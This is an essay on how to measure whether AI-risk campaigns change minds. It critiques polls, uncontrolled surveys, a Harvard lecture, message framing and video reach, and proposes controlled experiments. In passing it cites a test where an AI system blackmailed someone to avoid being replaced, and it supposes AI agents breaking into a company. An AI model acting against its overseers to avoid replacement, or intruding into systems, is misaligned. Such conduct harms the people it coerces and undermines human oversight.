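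A control group that reads nothing can't show whether people responded to the argument or just to being given one. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll that included a kind of placebo. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. The placebo, one of the eleven, was introduced as a reason to fear for humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates.

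In the main round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. A campaign that counted only those who moved up would claim to have persuaded one person in five, when the average had risen by little more than one percentage point. People also changed their estimates more often when they answered with a slider, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

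The argument that experts are worried raised estimates the least. A reader of the results suggested that this was because the text gave 5 per cent as an example of an expert's estimate, while half of the participants had started at 11 per cent or more. With only about 45 people per argument, the ranking could easily change if the study were repeated. But anyone who plans to have a celebrity quote an expert's figure should first find out what the audience already believes.

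In an earlier, smaller round, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. An honest briefing that includes the strongest objection may therefore persuade fewer people than a one-sided briefing. Campaigners who measure only how worried people become will learn to leave the objections out.

### Surveys without a control group

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival, surveyed Americans and Dutch people in December 2022. Each of ten groups of 50 answered questions, saw one news article or video about extinction by AI, and answered again. Participants ranked events that could cause human extinction in the next century. Depending on the article or video, between 26 and 64 per cent of a group ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. The average estimate of the chance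 that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

With no control group, nobody can tell how much of this was a change of belief. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked what could cause extinction. The Observatory did not measure how long the effect lasted. It cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but that doesn't show the same happened here.

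Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. They can usually guess that answer when they are asked the same question before and after a frightening video. Wilson's survey in *Effective AI Outreach* made the answer even easier to guess. He had 100 people read one of four short texts and then asked whether the reading had "impacted" their concern about catastrophic risks. The options were "less concerned", "no change" and three degrees of "more concerned". Because 79 per cent chose one of the last three, he called it a "definitive finding" that concern can be influenced this way. But he had not asked how concerned they were beforehand, every participant read a warning, and 20 of the 100 were his friends and relatives.

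In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran seven more surveys of 50 Americans each. An *Economist* item moved 52 per cent of its group, and two Fox News items moved about 30 per cent each. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more effective. That is plausible, but the items also differed in their speakers, scripts and length. After the first round, one reader had attributed the success of a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking to Hawking's reputation, while another attributed it to the smooth delivery of James Barrat, who also appeared in the clip. Settling this would require an experiment that changed only the speaker.

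The most useful figure from the two rounds may be the share of people who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction, which rose from 6.9 per cent in December 2022 to 12.3 per cent in April 2023. People answered before seeing any article or video, so that material could not have prompted their answers. The comparison is imperfect because the first round included Dutch respondents and the second did not. The Observatory describes the rise as growth of 178 per cent, but it was 78 per cent, since 12.3 is 178 per cent of 6.9.

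### A lecture at Harvard

The Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the hardest to generalise from. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of respondents did not change their answer. The median rose more because people chose from seven ranges, so it jumped by 20 points when the middle answer moved from "40–60 per cent" to "60–80 per cent". The average better reflects how little most people moved.

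The respondents selected themselves twice. First, they chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and even before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Second, only 89 of the roughly 180 people in the audience could be matched across both surveys. Another 40 answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the results look more favourable than they should.

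Most of the 15 newcomers raised their estimates, but none of the ten experts did. The experts may have noticed weaknesses in the argument, or they may have heard it all before. Ten people are too few to show that the case for extinction risk fails to persuade experts.

Nate Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so he had an interest in the outcome. He and Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who put objections to him on stage, list most of these limits themselves. They also found that newcomers became much more confident in their estimates. Nobody checked whether the newcomers could explain the argument or any of the objections, so they may have become more certain without understanding the issue any better.

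### Should campaigners talk about jobs and children instead?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should stop opening with extinction. The Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, had surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction do not mobilise people. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI feels unreal. They also pay more attention to information that relates to their own lives, and a takeover by machines does not.

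A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each set for motivating action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last overall. Google search data were consistent with this. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the open statements of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, after reports that a 16-year-old Californian had taken his own life after conversations with a chatbot.

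This is good evidence about which messages people prefer, but not about what they will do. A message can rank last out of six and still have an effect, as Johanna's articles about catastrophe did on support for regulation. People are also bad at predicting their own actions. In the foundation's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the three psychological effects apply to AI.

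Two newer experiments on other subjects suggest that making a danger feel personal does not always change people's policy views. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Americans use an AI tool to write a story about their own lives after cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. A placebo group used it to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average.

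| Subject | How close the danger felt, compared with placebo | Support for the policy, compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding | +0.80 | +0.10 (could be luck) |
| Satellite security | +0.90 | +0.67 |

Both dangers came to feel much closer, but support for the policy clearly rose only in the case of satellites. The researchers had expected a larger change for satellites because the subject is less polarising. AI may be becoming more polarising as the American parties take sides.

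The more serious objection to the Seismic strategy is that a campaigner who fears extinction but speaks only about jobs misleads her audience about her motives and aims. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the same measures, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, would help against both kinds of harm. But they concede that a campaign about children could win age limits for chatbots and get no further. Parents who joined to protect their children would then have what they wanted, and might feel deceived if campaigners told them that the campaign had really been about something else.

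The objection does not apply to a speaker who really is worried about jobs. Someone with both concerns can say so: "I'm worried about what chatbots do to children, and about losing control of more powerful systems. The same safety tests would help with both." A campaign could test this message against one that mentions only children. If the first wins fewer supporters, the campaign should accept that loss in order to tell people everything it wants. Either way, it should not report support for protecting children as support for preventing extinction.

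### From 1.6 million views to people changed

Campaigns that pay for videos usually judge them by reach. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch (2025) proposed a better measure than views, the "quality-adjusted viewer minute". They multiply views by the length of the video and the share of it that people watch, then adjust for the audience, the accuracy of the message and how well it fits the aims of AI safety. This still measures watching, and the adjustments depend on judgement. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that makes videos about AI, estimated that an hour of watching is worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading its website, a hundredfold range.

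A campaign that wants to know how many minds it changed could use this formula instead:

people changed = unique viewers × share who finish × difference from a control group × share of the effect that lasts

The 1.6 million views that ControlAI got from one paid collaboration are the only real figure in this example. All the other numbers are invented.

| Step | Invented figure | People left |
|---|---|---|
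| Unique viewers, since some people watch twice | 1.1 million | 1,100,000 |
| Share who finish | 35% | 385,000 |
| Difference from a control group | 6 percentage points | 23,100 |
| Share of the effect left after a month | 40% | 9,240 |

The third row needs an experiment. Suppose the campaign recruits 1,000 people and chooses 500 at random to watch the video, while the others watch one of the same length about something else. Afterwards, 31 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second say that governments should require safety tests for AI. The campaign can credit the video only with the 6-point difference, because a quarter of people would have said so anyway. The last row needs a second survey of both groups a month later, preferably one that includes questions on other subjects so that people don't guess its purpose.

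The estimate of 9,240 people is much less precise than it looks. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the 6-point effect is about 5.6 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost 12 points. That uncertainty alone means the final figure could be anywhere from about 700 to about 18,000 people. The campaign should publish this range and recruit more people if it needs to compare two videos.

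The formula also leaves out anything viewers learn before switching off and anyone they tell about the video. People who choose to watch a presenter they like may respond more strongly than paid participants, or less strongly if they already agree. Even so, the formula can show which step loses the most people, and it makes costs comparable. If the invented video cost $50,000, the campaign paid about 3 cents per view but more than $5 for each person whose belief changed.

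### Adding a test of understanding

More worry is not always a success. As the surveys after Angelina Jolie's article showed, most people can know a famous person's story while few understand the risk. A campaign should therefore test what viewers learned as well as how they feel. After a video about Anthropic's blackmail test, it could ask people whether these statements are true:

- The AI system blackmailed someone at a real company. (False)
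- The researchers had left it few other ways to avoid being replaced. (True)
- Models from only one company did this. (False)

The control group has to answer the questions too, because people can guess the right answers. Suppose that 12 per cent of those who saw the video support safety tests and get all three answers right, compared with 9 per cent of the control group. The difference is 3 points instead of 6, and the hypothetical total falls from 9,240 people to 4,620.

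The same questions can show whether the video misled people. If 22 per cent of its viewers think the blackmail happened at a real company, compared with 10 per cent of the control group, the difference is 12 percentage points. If that mistaken belief persists at the same rate as the support, the video would have misinformed 18,480 people, twice as many as it persuaded. The campaign could not learn this from the number of views.

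True-or-false questions only catch mistakes that somebody thought of in advance. Asking people to explain their answers in their own words can reveal others. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed with the one-sentence 2023 statement and why, then sorted the explanations of those who disagreed by theme. A campaign should also read the explanations of those who agree, because people can support the statement without understanding it, for example if they do so because they think robots are already conscious.

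A campaign should also keep people who fail the comprehension test in its results, because it needs to count viewers who finished the video but misunderstood it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* gave each reader nine comprehension questions and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven right. That made sense for a study of how wording affects people who have read a text properly. But it left 162 of 200 people in one group and 191 of 200 in another, so the groups may no longer have been quite alike.

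### An experiment for briefings

Campaigns that brief politicians could run a better test than most of those above at little extra cost. They can't meet every legislator in the same month, so they can draw lots to decide who waits. The economists in Indonesia did much the same when they randomised which celebrities posted first.

A campaign might list 200 legislators and pair them by party, chamber and what they have already said about AI. It tosses a coin to decide which member of each pair to invite now and which to invite in six months. Before sending any invitations, it writes down which kinds of public statement it will count. Six months later, someone who doesn't know which legislators were invited first searches the official record, newspapers and social media for statements about AI risk. They check each statement against its source, using the five questions about who found it, under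 what conditions, how often, with what certainty and what follows.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 15 of the 100 legislators invited first have made an accurate statement about AI risk, compared with 5 of the 100 still waiting. The difference is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 8, so the briefings probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain. The campaign needs to count everyone it invited, including those who never replied, because legislators who accept are likely to be more interested already. Comparing only those who came with those still waiting would repeat the problem of the Harvard lecture. If 40 of the 100 accepted, and an unanswered invitation has no effect, the campaign can estimate the effect on those who came by dividing 10 points by 0.4, which gives 25 points.

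This design also accounts for outside events, which make national polls hard to interpret. If AI agents break into another company during those six months, both groups will hear about it. The design works less well when legislators talk to each other. ControlAI's supporters introduced their colleagues to the campaign, and if a briefed legislator persuades one who is still waiting, the measured difference shrinks. A campaign could reduce this problem by randomizing regions or committees instead of individuals, but it would then need more legislators. Legislators rarely speak about AI, so a small campaign may have to combine several rounds before it can conclude anything.

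Legislators' public statements may differ from their beliefs, but the statements are what reach voters and ministers, and anyone can check them. The searcher should count inaccurate statements as carefully as accurate ones. If the legislators invited first have made twelve false claims about AI and those invited second have made three, the campaign can still correct the briefing before the second group hears it.
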